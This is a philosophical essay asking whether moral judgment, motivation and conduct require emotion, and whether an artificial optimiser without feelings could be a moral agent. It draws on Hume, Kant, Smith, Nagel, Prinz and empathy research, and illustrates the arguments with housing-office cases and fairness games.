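# Does Morality Need Emotion, and Can Artificial Agents Do Without It?

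## What does it mean to say that morality needs emotion?

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how far morality depends on emotion. One question is whether a person who felt no sympathy, guilt or anger could tell right from wrong, or would care about the difference. Another is whether agents in general need emotion to be moral, which matters for artificial agents because they may feel nothing at all. People on every side use the same words for different claims, and one example can distinguish several of them.

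Two hypothetical officials in a city housing office each have the file of a family that has lost its flat. One feels nothing for the family, but she checks its income and size against a fair rule, finds that it qualifies and signs the grant. The other cries as he reads his file, then puts it away and goes home without acting on it.

Moral judgment is the verdict that an act or arrangement is right, wrong, fair or unfair. Moral motivation is the pull to act on such a verdict, or on concern for the people affected. Moral conduct is what the agent then does. The tearful official has surely judged that the family ought to get help, and he may feel some pull to provide it, but he doesn't act. The unfeeling official signs the grant, but we don't know her judgment or motivation. Her signature would look the same whether she thinks the grant is right and signs for that reason, thinks it right but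 signs because the city pays her to, or has no view about right and wrong and knows only what the rule book requires.

Research on the subject often confuses moral judgments with decisions about how to act. The philosopher Daniel Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, criticizes the neurologist Antonio Damasio and others for this. Someone who breaks moral rules may still sincerely judge that breaking them is wrong.

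Strong feeling also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who did most to ground morality in feeling, saw that kindness to the person in front of us can conflict with justice. *Empathy and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen 2016) quotes his remark that "Judges take from a poor man to give to a rich." A tearful official who did act might give the grant to a family that the fair rule ranks lower.

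### Empathy, sympathy and solidarity

"Feeling for someone" covers several different states. The table gives the sense that each term has here, with an example from the housing office.

| Term | Meaning | At the housing office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional contagion | Catching a feeling from other people and taking it for one's own | The waiting room is tense, and the official grows tense |
| Empathy | Feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it | The official feels some of the mother's fear, and knows that the fear is hers |
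| Perspective-taking, or cognitive empathy | Working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without sharing it | The official realises that a delay will frighten her |
| Sympathy | Concern for another's welfare | The official wants her to have a home |
| Compassion | Sympathy with someone in serious trouble | The same concern, because she is sleeping in a car |
| Personal distress | Feeling bad oneself at another's trouble | The official wants the file out of sight |
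| Solidarity | Taking sides with a group and sharing its burdens, from fellow feeling or from duty | The official joins the tenants' campaign and risks a promotion |

The distinctions among the feelings broadly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry, which also explains how one can occur without another. Sympathy does not require a shared feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to produce it. Empathy does not always lead to sympathy. An observer can share so much of another person's pain that empathy turns into personal distress and leaves no room for concern. This may be what happened to the tearful official. Swindlers need perspective-taking as much as nurses do, because it involves no goodwill of its own.

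These states tend to occur together. A mourner at a child's funeral may become sad because others are, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and worry about work at home. This makes experiments hard to compare, because a study of "empathy" may have measured any of these states.

Unlike the others, solidarity need not be a feeling. The word comes from a French legal term, itself taken from Roman law, for a joint debt in which each signatory is liable for the whole sum. Philosophers now distinguish solidarity *among* the members of a group from solidarity *with* a group to which one does not belong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) covers the dispute over which is true solidarity. Avery Kolers thinks that solidarity means deferring to a disadvantaged group about what its cause requires. Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that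 it means acting together against a shared adversity, so that sending money to earthquake victims is only charity. Sangiovanni's definition has trouble with cases like that of the French philosopher Simone Weil, who as a girl gave up sugar because the soldiers at the front had none. The wider sense in the table includes all of these.

English had no word "empathy" until 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" for something close to it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith let the word cover "our fellow-feeling with any passion whatever", including joy and resentment, and kept "pity" and "compassion" for fellow-feeling with sorrow. He explained sympathy as an act of imagination. The senses cannot convey what a man on the rack suffers, so the onlooker imagines himself in the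 man's place and feels a weaker version of the pain.

For Hume, sympathy was a mechanism, not a passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* supplement describes its steps: an observer sees the outward signs of a passion and forms an idea of it, which becomes so vivid that it turns into the passion itself. Hume therefore based morality on the human tendency to pick up one another's pleasures and pains rather than on kindness.

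### What counts as an emotion

The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) entry is a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her face changes, her attention fixes on the bear, and she is ready to run. Theorists have never agreed on which of these parts make the episode fear. Some think the feeling is essential, others the appraisal, and others the readiness to act.

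Whether a machine can have emotions depends largely on which definition of emotion we choose. A program that ranks housing claims by urgency already makes something like an appraisal. If a high rank causes it to drop its other work, it also has something like focused attention and a readiness to act. A robot could have bodily changes of a sort, though a program on a server has no body. No one knows how to confirm from behaviour alone that a machine feels anything. William James, the American psychologist, held that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur, so on his view a program without a body has no emotions, however it behaves. A theorist who identifies emotions with evaluations, or with states that drive action, has much less reason to deny that such a program could have them. The term "functional emotion" leaves the matter open, because it means an internal state that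 affects behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the agent feels anything.

For the purposes of the debate, Eggers uses "emotion" much more loosely, to cover every state that is not a belief, including desires. Many writers on moral feeling use it just as loosely. If any goal that moves an agent to act is an emotion, then "morality needs emotion" comes close to "moral action needs a goal", and even a chess program has a goal. The narrower question worth debating is whether something that lacked states such as sympathy, guilt and anger could still judge and act morally.

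### Four claims of necessity

Jesse Prinz points out in *Against Empathy* that one thing can be a precondition of another in more than one way. He was writing about empathy, but the point holds for emotion in general, and "morality needs emotion" can mean at least four things.

The constitutive claim is that emotion is part of moral judgment itself. On this view, judging that a housing office treated a family unfairly means, at least partly, feeling indignation about it. Someone who lacks that feeling may still have some other thought about the case, such as a belief about what the regulations forbid, but isn't making a moral judgment.

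The causal claim is that emotion causes each moral judgment or act but need not be part of it. Kauppinen states a strict version for empathy, on which whenever someone judges a situation that stirs feeling in another person, empathy with that person is among the causes of the judgment. Claims of this form are easy to test in principle, since one clear case of a judgment made without the emotion refutes them.

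A developmental claim can survive that refutation, namely that human beings need emotion to *become* moral, even if they can later do without it. Kauppinen describes how this might work. A child meets several victims of cheating, shares their hurt, and comes to disapprove of the cheats. The child generalises from these cases to a rule against cheating, and as an adult can condemn a fraud without feeling anything for its victims. The unfeeling official may be such an adult. Prinz rejects the claim that moral development needs empathy, while *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that it may still be true, at least for some forms of morality.

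There is also a collective version, in which a society keeps the norms that suit its members' feelings and passes them on to people who need not feel anything when they learn them. A machine that learned its norms from human writing would be in much the same position, because the emotions that helped shape its morality would be those of humans.

The universal claim is that any possible agent, however it is built, needs emotion to be moral. It is the only one of the four claims that would settle the question for machines. It is also the hardest to support with evidence from people, because what is true of people may not hold for agents built differently, just as all flying birds have feathers but aeroplanes fly without them. Eggers notes that when researchers call emotion "necessary", they mean a psychological regularity with no known exceptions, and that one can always conceive of the same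 event happening another way.

The constitutive claim, that moral judgments are made of emotion, would close this gap by ruling out moral judgment in any agent without emotion, but only if their composition is what makes them moral judgments. Water is what it is because of its composition, so when chemists found that local samples were H2O, the result held for water everywhere. Flight is a matter of what a thing does, so a list of the materials in a wing doesn't show what flight requires. A finding about what moral judgment is made of in humans therefore extends to machines if moral judgment resembles water, but applies only to humans if it resembles flight. Brain scans cannot settle which it resembles, and most of the human evidence bears only on the constitutive, causal and developmental claims.

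Each of the four can also be about judgment, motivation or conduct. The unfeeling official is a counterexample to only one combination, the claim that every right act results from a feeling. She was applying a fair rule that someone had already written. Her case doesn't show whether an agent like her could have written the rule, or would notice if it were unfair.

### Sentimentalists, rationalists and the link to action

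The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) borrows a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The work would normally cost more than 600 euros, but he asks for nothing. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch in front of him without offering him any. A few days later, the neighbour mentions a diving course they could take together for about 150 euros. The handyman says he would love to go but cannot afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people who hear the story have a bad feeling about the neighbour and also think he behaved wrongly.

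Sentimentalists hold that moral judgments consist in feelings or depend on them. Some say that feelings explain why people make the moral judgments they do, others that the judgments are themselves feelings, and others that people come to know right from wrong through feelings. A philosopher can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Rationalists hold that reason alone can establish moral judgments and move people to act on them. David Hume is the classic source for the view that reason alone cannot move people to act, and Immanuel Kant for the view that it can.

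A separate dispute is about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate people to act. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it, though most allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat this motivation. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. They hold that a judgment motivates a person only in combination with something else, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people happen to have.

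The test case is the amoralist, a clear-headed person who calls acts right and wrong but does not care. Externalists think such a person is possible. Internalists reply that the amoralist is not really making moral judgments. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) entry, they compare him to an unrepentant criminal who tells the court that his act was "wrong" in the hope of a shorter sentence. They would think the same of the unfeeling official if her verdict did not motivate her at all. But internalism requires motivation, which may not require feeling. An internalist who is also a rationalist can accept that she judges sincerely and acts on her judgment without feeling anything.

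### Optimisers and two games about fairness

An optimiser is an agent that picks whichever action scores highest on a given measure, called its objective. Suppose a city has one training grant left, which would raise Ana's yearly earnings by 4,000 euros or those of Ben, who is much poorer, by 3,000. An optimiser whose objective is total earnings gives the grant to Ana. If the city changes the objective so that each extra euro Ben earns counts twice, giving him the grant scores 6,000, and the optimiser chooses him even though the change has given it no sympathy for him.

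Economists and psychologists study fairness with small games played for money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Say Ana has 10 euros to divide and offers Ben 2. If Ben rejects the offer, he gives up 2 euros to cost her 8. An agent that maximises only its own money would accept, because 2 is more than 0, and for the same reason it would accept a single cent.

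People often refuse offers like Ana's, which makes the game a natural place to look for anger at unfair treatment, but refusal alone does not prove anger. The optimiser would also refuse if its objective were changed to its own money minus half the amount by which the other player is ahead. Accepting would then score 2 − ½ × (8 − 2) = −1, while rejecting would score 0.

Third-party punishment adds an observer, who can pay to punish someone for dividing a sum unfairly. Ana again keeps 8 euros and gives Ben 2, but this time Ben cannot refuse. Carla, the observer, has 5 euros of her own, and every euro she spends takes 3 from Ana. If Carla spends 2, Ana drops from 8 to 2, Ben still has 2 and Carla is left with 3. Ana has done nothing to Carla, so Carla cannot be punishing her out of resentment at her own treatment. She could be indignant on Ben's behalf, or she could be following a rule without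 feeling anything.

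## Can moral reasons move an agent that feels nothing?

Carla, the observer who pays to punish Ana, might be following a rule without feeling any indignation. On Hume's view, a rule alone could not move her to act; she would also have to want something, such as to keep the rule or to see greedy people lose money. Philosophers now call this view the Humean theory of motivation. It seems to imply that nobody can be moral without emotion, but whether it does depends on what a want is.

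### Hume's argument

The argument comes from Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In modern terms it runs as follows:

1. Action needs a desire. An agent acts only if it wants something and takes the action to be a way of getting it.
2. Belief alone produces no desire. Reasoning can lead to a new desire only if it starts from one that the agent already has.
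3. Moral motivation therefore rests on a desire that reasoning alone did not supply.

Hume examined two kinds of reasoning to show that belief alone produces no desire. Mathematical reasoning deals with relations between ideas, and it affects what people do only when they have a use for the result. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt. People also learn what causes what by reasoning from experience, but someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect will not act on that knowledge. Hume concluded that reasoning can direct a motive but never supplies one, which is why he called reason "the slave of the passions".

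Hume also argued that reason can never contradict a passion, because a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be false. He thought anger does not refer to an object any more than thirst does. This is hard to accept, since people are angry at someone about something and can be wrong about both. Hume allowed that a man who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it when he learns it tastes bad. But the man's mistake was in his belief about the fruit, and he still wants things that taste good.

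Later in the *Treatise*, Hume used this argument about motivation to conclude that moral judgments cannot come from reason alone, since they influence what people do. Philosophers still dispute whether he meant that moral judgments are not beliefs, as Eggers notes in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* (2015).

Neil Sinhababu, who defends a modern version of the theory, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. The optimiser that maximises total earnings can work out that it should check Ana's employment record before giving her the training grant, because the check serves a goal it already has. But it could learn everything about Ben's poverty and still give his euros no extra weight. The orthogonality thesis similarly holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

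Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) is the best-known modern defence of the claim that action needs a desire. It relies on a distinction between beliefs and desires that philosophers often explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective should change the notes. Beliefs are like the notes and desires are like the list. Smith argued that acting for a reason means having a goal, that having a goal means being disposed to make the world fit it, and that any such state is a desire.

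In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law calls the Humean view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind. But in *Humeans, anti-Humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replied that Michael Smith's arguments do not settle the matter, because an opponent can grant that every action involves a desire and still hold that a belief produced that desire.

### Does a desire have to be felt?

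Even if Hume's argument succeeds, its conclusion is about desire. Extending it to emotion takes a further step, which Hume himself gave a reason to doubt. He described "calm passions", such as benevolence and kindness to children, which produce little feeling and which people notice mainly through their effects. People mistake them for reason because reasoning also produces little feeling. On this account, the unfeeling official in the housing office may have a calm passion for fairness.

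Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, describes a man who is crossing a road when he sees a truck coming in the distance. He believes he is in danger and wants to avoid it, and he walks calmly to the other side. He has the belief and the desire that belong to fear, but he isn't afraid. Desires also persist when nobody is feeling them. A mother wants her son to do well even on an afternoon when she never thinks of him.

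Such cases support Michael Smith's view that a desire is a disposition to bring something about. If he is right, Hume's argument shows that a moral agent needs goals, which an optimiser has. One may object that this definition is too broad, since a thermostat is also disposed to bring something about. A Humean can add requirements, such as having beliefs and being able to find new routes to a goal when the old ones fail, but many programs would still qualify. Or the Humean can insist that real desires involve pleasure at the thought of getting what one wants. But the more feeling a desire requires, the less plausible it becomes that all action requires a desire. We can say that a chess program makes moves in order to win without supposing that it looks forward to winning.

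Hume thought that human desires begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain. That may be true of people, but an optimiser gets its objective from whoever built or trained it.

Moral motivation requires a goal of the right kind, either to do what is right or to make things better for the people affected. An optimiser that maximises total earnings has a goal but no concern for fairness, so it is not morally motivated. Hume's argument does not imply that an agent must feel something to have a moral goal.

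### Duty without sympathy

Kant denied that morality depends on desire for its force. He thought the rule against lying holds for all rational beings, not only humans, so it cannot depend on feelings that humans happen to have. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a philanthropist who enjoys making other people happy until his own grief leaves him with no sympathy for them. The man "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps them anyway, because it is his duty. Kant thinks his help has real moral worth only now, because before he was doing what he liked, which happened to be right.

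Many readers find this verdict cold, but one can reject it and still think that such a man is possible. A Humean will say that he must want something, if only to do his duty. Hume even counts a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions, which would describe the man's motive well. Kant's story doesn't rule this out, so it cannot prove that reason alone moved the philanthropist. It does make it plausible that someone could help others without feeling any sympathy for them.

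Kant thought the philanthropist would still feel respect, which reason itself produces. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argues that people tend to treat their own wishes as if they were laws for everyone. Recognising the moral law strikes down this self-conceit, and that hurts. But removing an obstacle to the law has the same effect as promoting it, so the humiliation is also a positive feeling of respect for the law. Kant admitted that nobody can explain how a mere idea could affect feeling like this.

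Ware (2014) writes that the details of Kant's position "still remain elusive". Kant calls the feeling of respect an effect of the law and not its cause, yet he also calls it the only moral motive. Eggers, in *Moral motivation in early 18th century moral rationalism*, mentions the resulting split between "intellectualists" and "affectivists". Roughly, intellectualists think recognising the law moves people and the feeling is a by-product, while affectivists think people need the feeling to act.

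Kant thought that respect for the moral law requires a capacity for feeling. He held that a supreme being, having no such capacity, could not have this respect and would not need it, because nothing in such a being resists the law. Lacking feelings does not make an optimiser a being of that kind. Its objective can conflict with the moral law as badly as human selfishness does, and it may have nothing like the practical reason that Kant thought would move a perfect being.

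Jeanette Kennett defends a modern version of Kant's view, which Scholten van Aschat (2025) discusses in *Modern sentimentalism is generally 'Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes'*. Kennett points to autistic people who have trouble working out what others feel but still follow moral norms conscientiously, and she thinks respect for reasons moves them. Victoria McGeer replies that the motive may be an emotional concern for order. Heidi Maibom answers that McGeer's agents must already see which ends give them reasons to act, so McGeer's theory is closer to Kant's than she thinks. That doesn't make the emotion redundant, because a Humean will still ask what makes someone who sees a reason act on it. Researchers also disagree about how far autistic people lack empathy.

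Adam Smith agreed that sympathy is often too weak, but he replaced it with something other than pure reason. He imagines that an earthquake has swallowed China. A humane man in Europe would say how sorry he was, reflect on the uncertainty of life, perhaps consider the effect on trade, and then go back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger.

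Smith explained this by "reason, principle, conscience", which he pictured as an impartial spectator who reminds the man that he is only one person among many. He did not think the "feeble spark of benevolence" could explain it. In the next paragraph he calls the motive "a stronger love, a more powerful affection", the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of one's own character, so he is less close to Kant than his appeal to reason makes him sound. His example is therefore evidence against the idea that fellow feeling restrains selfishness, but not against the idea that some feeling does.

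Smith also thought that moral rules grow out of feelings. Someone who watches a man murder a trusting friend detests the act at once, without consulting a rule, and later forms the rule from reactions like this one. Other people can then learn the rule. He compared the rules of justice to those of grammar because both are precise, and he thought a person might learn to act justly by following them. He thought that generosity and prudence have no rules this precise. On this view the unfeeling official could be perfectly just by following rules that people with feelings had made, but she would have no precise rules to follow for being kind.

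### Can a reason create a desire?

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that action involves a desire but denies that the desire has to come first. He argues against the view that all moral justification ends in "the rationally gratuitous presence of the emotion of sympathy".

Some desires, like hunger, just occur. Others, which Nagel calls "motivated" desires, arise because the agent sees a reason for something. Philippa Foot gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. The man does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but according to Nagel, we say so only because we know why he is shopping. His belief about tomorrow explains both the shopping and the desire, so we don't need a separate desire to explain why he went.

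Nagel thinks the belief can do this because the man sees himself as one person who lives through time, with a tomorrow as real as today. Altruism works the same way, except that he sees himself as one person among others who are equally real. If his own pain is a reason for someone to help him, then another person's pain is a reason for him to help. This is the thought behind the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The argument depends on consistency, and someone could see its force without feeling sorry for anyone.

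Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks the central step fails. Even if "he wants to avoid hunger" follows from "he is shopping because he believes it will prevent hunger", as Nagel claims, the desire may still help cause the shopping. Similarly, it follows from a man's having sunburn that he was in the sun, and the sun caused the burn. This objection seems right. It leaves open whether beliefs can produce desires, but it removes a popular reason for thinking they do. Pigden finds that Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all relied on Nagel's passage, and that Dancy, who went furthest and gave desires no causal role in any action, offered no other argument.

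Pigden also imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. If Nagel is right, her awareness that it would be wrong to eat someone's brain could stop her, even if she had no prior desire to spare him or to do what is right. If she eats it anyway, Nagel's followers can say that she isn't fully rational, because being rational includes responding to such reasons. Pigden thinks this reply wins the argument by definition. It also wouldn't help anyone design an artificial agent. An optimiser that ignored people's interests would still ignore them after we called it irrational, unless it was built to respond to moral reasons.

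### The amoralist and the charge of fetishism

Internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, is hard to combine with Hume's theory that beliefs do not motivate without a separate desire. If Hume is right and moral judgments are beliefs, it should be possible to make a moral judgment and not care. Some philosophers conclude that moral judgments are something more like desires than beliefs. Followers of Kant and Nagel say that some beliefs motivate without a separate desire. Externalists accept that a person can make a moral judgment and not care. None of these positions is defined in terms of feeling, and an agent that felt nothing could fit any of them.

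The amoralist is the externalist's main example, and some philosophers think psychopaths are real-life amoralists. A program could be one too. Suppose it sorts housing decisions into fair and unfair as well as any judge, but the result doesn't affect anything else it does. An internalist would say it only predicts what people call unfair. An externalist could say that, if it has beliefs at all, it makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. Intuition has not settled such cases. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, surveyed laypeople and found "surprisingly little support" for the best-known versions of internalism.

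One argument for internalism is that morality gives people reasons, and could hardly guide their actions if it didn't motivate them. In *Moral Rationalism and Moral Motivation*, Klocksiem (2020) denies that moral facts are necessarily linked to motivation. Morality might still guide action without motivating everyone, just as a signpost can guide travellers even if some of them don't want to reach the town.

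Michael Smith, who defends the Humean theory, has a different argument for internalism. He holds that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, for instance because of depression. He asks how externalists can explain the change in motivation that follows a change in moral judgment. Suppose an official has been pressing for a rule that gives flats to the families who have waited longest. A colleague convinces her that it would be fairer to put the poorest families first. If she is a good person, she will then start pressing for the new rule.

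When someone's moral judgment changes and their motivation changes with it, an internalist can say that the new judgment brought the new motivation. An externalist needs a standing desire to connect the two, most obviously a desire to do whatever is right. Michael Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong motive, because they care directly about poor families, honesty or their friends. In his view, someone who cared about these things only because they turned out to be right would be making a fetish of morality, like a husband who visits his sick wife only because morality requires it. *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (2007) says that the argument raises the question of what the content of moral motivation is.

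Externalists reply that a desire to do right can exist alongside direct concern. The official can care about poor families for their own sake and also want to get the rule right, and the second desire is useful when she is unsure or has just changed her mind. It may also lead her to care about things she had overlooked, and she may later care about them directly. Sometimes the desire to do right is admirable on its own. Kant's grieving philanthropist has lost his direct concern for others and helps only because it is right, which looks more like decency than fetishism.

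I find this reply strong enough to block the charge.

Whether or not externalists make the desire to do right a good person's only motive, the dispute is about what good people want, not what they feel. A desire to do right can be as calm as any other desire.

### Do moral judgments contain emotions?

Some internalists do appeal to emotion. *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (Wang, 2023) sets out Jesse Prinz's argument that moral judgments motivate because they consist of emotional attitudes, and emotional attitudes motivate. On this view, to judge that stealing is wrong is to have a negative emotion towards stealing, or at least a disposition to have one. A person can therefore say "torture is wrong" calmly, as long as a real case would make her angry. Prinz remarks that if he were never outraged by gender discrimination, his support for equality would be lip service.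 He replies to the amoralist in *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (Prinz, 2006) that moral judgments which don't motivate are "parasitic" on ordinary ones that do.

Linda Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, makes a more limited claim. She starts with on-the-spot judgments such as "that was rude" or "he is pitiful", and thinks nobody can see a man as pitiful in this way without feeling pity. The feeling fades when people talk about cases they have only heard of, and may be absent when they use abstract words such as "duty" and "right". The motivation fades with it. So on Zagzebski's account, the unfeeling official could still judge that the family has a right to the grant, but the judgment would not move her to sign.

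Corns and Cowan (2021), in *Moral motivation and the affective appeal*, dispute the premise that emotions motivate. As Wang reports, they point to evidence that the brain has separate systems for liking and wanting. Smokers crave nicotine although it gives them little euphoria. Drugs that block dopamine reduce addicts' cravings, but the addicts rate the pleasure of amphetamine as high as before. If liking and wanting can occur separately, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling need not move anyone. In one of Corns and Cowan's everyday examples, a woman who knows she always feels guilty after a night out, for no good reason, may ignore the guilt and go out again. In another, someone who has seen too much terrible news may despair of the world and give up activism. Sverdlik's example of grief is similar, since a mourner may know there is nothing left to do.

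A defender of emotion-based internalism can say that guilt still motivates the woman but her knowledge outweighs it, since internalists never claimed that moral motivation always prevails. The former activist's despair is harder to explain. Perhaps her indignation still motivates her a little and the despair overwhelms it, but then not every emotion about injustice moves people to fight it.

Wang answers the evidence about liking and wanting differently. Prinz and Zagzebski both rely on the idea that an emotion is a readiness to act, rather than claiming that emotions motivate by being pleasant or unpleasant. A frightened swimmer's body, for example, prepares for the effort of getting back to shore. Wang develops this idea into a theory of emotions as action tendencies with goals. The reply works, but it creates a problem for anyone who thinks that morality needs *feeling*. If anger motivates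 because it prepares the agent to stop an injustice, and not because of how it feels, then an agent that felt nothing would also be motivated if it had a functional emotion, a state that did the same job.

### Which claims of necessity do the arguments support?

Emotion-based internalism is the only one of these arguments that supports the constitutive claim, that emotion is part of moral judgment. Prinz supports this claim for moral judgments in general, if dispositions to feel emotions count, and Zagzebski supports it for judgments made on the spot. Internalism alone and the fetishism argument do not support it, because they link judgment to motivation without linking either to emotion.

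Hume supports the causal claim, that emotion causes each moral act, if calm passions count as emotions. Adam Smith's earthquake example supports the claim when the emotion is love of what is honourable, but counts against it when the emotion is fellow feeling. Kant rejects the claim for sympathy. He can accept it for respect in human beings, but only if the affectivists have read him correctly. Nagel's argument, if it worked, would count against the claim for every emotion. Of the views discussed here, only Smith's account of where moral rules come from supports the developmental claim, that people need emotion to become moral.

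Hume's argument supports the claim that no agent of any kind can act morally unless it has goals, in the sense of wanting something. But none of the arguments shows that every possible moral agent must have feelings, and Kant expressly denied that they must.

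## If some emotion is needed, must it be empathy?

Prinz thinks moral judgments consist of emotions but denies that empathy is one of them. A sentimentalist can agree with Hume that moral judgment requires feeling but deny that the feeling has to match that of the person affected. Prinz also argues that people would often judge better with less empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom reaches a similar conclusion in a 2016 book with the same title as Prinz's paper, *Against Empathy*.

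### Judging without empathy

Suppose a man robs a stranger. An onlooker who empathises with the victim will feel frightened and helpless. But if the onlooker disapproves of the robber, she feels angry with him, which is a different emotion with a different target. Likewise, someone who is helped feels grateful and the helper may feel pity, while an onlooker who approves feels admiration. Prinz concludes that empathy isn't a component of moral judgment.

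Prinz rejects the reply that the onlooker is sharing the victim's anger, because the victim of a pickpocket may not have noticed the theft yet. Also, anger at a wrong is already a form of disapproval, so if the onlooker gets it from the victim, the victim must have disapproved first.

Empathy might still cause some moral judgments without being part of them, but it doesn't cause all of them, so the causal claim, in its strict form, is false of empathy. Prinz's simplest counterexample is a crime against oneself. A woman whose bicycle is stolen is outraged, but not because she empathises with herself. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, replies that her outrage is moral only if she would also disapprove of the theft of a stranger's bicycle, and he traces that disapproval to empathy. Prinz thinks she has learned to be angry at stealing, whoever the victim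 is. Even if Kauppinen is right, empathy did not cause her judgment about her own bicycle. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, defend empathy but concede that it can't be necessary for every moral attitude.

On Kauppinen's theory, adults can apply a rule that they or others first formed through empathy, like the child who came to condemn cheating. That would explain how people can condemn tax evasion, another of Prinz's examples, without picturing anyone's suffering.

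A harder example comes from Prinz's companion paper, which *Not By Empathy Alone* excerpts. Many people think it wrong to kill a healthy man so that his organs can save five patients, although five dying people should arouse more empathy than one. Kauppinen answers that the relevant empathy is with resentment rather than pain. The man would resent being used as a means to save others. But the five might resent being left to die, so we need a way to choose between his resentment and theirs. Kauppinen's test is whether an impartial observer could share the resentment, so the explanation now depends heavily on impartiality.

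### Learning right from wrong

Prinz uses ordinary punishment as a counterexample to the claim that moral development requires empathy. A girl hits another child, and adults shout at her, send her to her room or take away something she enjoys. She feels fear, sadness and shame, and worries that the adults will stop loving her. She also copies their outrage and later directs it at other children who hit. She now has a bad feeling about hitting, without ever having had to share her victim's pain.

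*In defense of empathy* (Passos-Ferreira, 2015) objects that children cannot pick up every moral emotion by copying, because guilt and shame are harder to see than fear and anger, which show in people's faces. Passos-Ferreira thinks children acquire guilt and shame by imagining how their victims feel and how other people regard what they did. She may be right, but much of that imagining is perspective-taking, which her definition of empathy includes and Prinz's does not.

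Prinz also cites a 1979 study by the psychologist Nancy Eisenberg-Berg as evidence that empathy has no active part in moral reasoning until high school. *From ape empathy to human morality?* disputes his reading. Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four stories. In one, a village with just enough food for itself has to decide whether to help a neighbouring village that has lost its crops in a flood. A young child has to imagine being responsible for a whole village and respond to people she can't see, so the task may miss empathy that she would show towards a crying friend. Even so, second-graders often gave reasons such as "I'd help because he's hungry".

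The paper limits its developmental claim to the part of morality that concerns helping, and allows that children may learn prohibitions without empathy. This is more plausible than a claim about all of morality, but nobody has shown that it is true. Scolding can make a child feel bad about hitting, but it is less clear how it would teach the child to notice that someone is hungry. However, a child who says "because he's hungry" may feel sympathy without sharing any distress, and the clinical cases that both sides cite usually involve several deficits at once. Passos-Ferreira restricts her claim to human beings and accepts that a moral system without empathy is possible.

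### Anger, guilt, disgust and admiration

Prinz uses the conservative campaign against gay marriage as a counterexample to the claim that moral motivation requires empathy. The campaigners had little empathy for the couples and could not point to any clear victims, but repugnance moved them to act on what they believed was a moral truth.

He also thinks empathy is a weak motive. He cites a meta-analysis in which empathy correlated only weakly with helping, and only when helping required little sacrifice. Guilt seems to be a stronger motive. In one experiment, people who had given electric shocks to an innocent person later made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who had not.

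The best evidence against Prinz comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson, who found that people led to empathise with a peer would sometimes take electric shocks rather than watch the peer receive them. Prinz replies that these people may also have wanted to avoid guilt and to feel good about helping. Batson had evidence that neither motive was enough by itself, but he had not ruled out that the two together were enough.

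Persson and Savulescu think that Prinz contradicts himself, because he also complains that empathy leads people to play favourites. In another of Batson's experiments, participants read about a patient called Sheri who was waiting for treatment. Most declined to move her ahead of needier patients, but when the experimenters encouraged them to empathise with her, most moved her up, so empathy clearly motivated them. Prinz can reply that moving Sheri up the list required no sacrifice from the participants, so the result fits his view that empathy works when helping requires little sacrifice.

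Prinz proposes several emotions in place of empathy. People feel anger when someone causes harm or violates rights, disgust at acts they see as polluting the body, and contempt for offences against the community. They feel guilt at their own wrongs and admiration for good deeds. He thinks these emotions reach further than empathy because they respond to types of action rather than to individuals. Someone can be furious about a genocide without feeling the terror of any of its victims, who may be too many and too far away to empathize with.

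But people can also get angry about the wrong things. Persson and Savulescu point out that adults can teach children to be outraged when people work on Sundays. To explain why theft is wrong and Sunday work isn't, we have to mention that theft hurts someone, and Prinz advises people not to dwell on particular victims. He does want them to measure harm, but then they identify what is wrong by measuring harm, and their anger follows.

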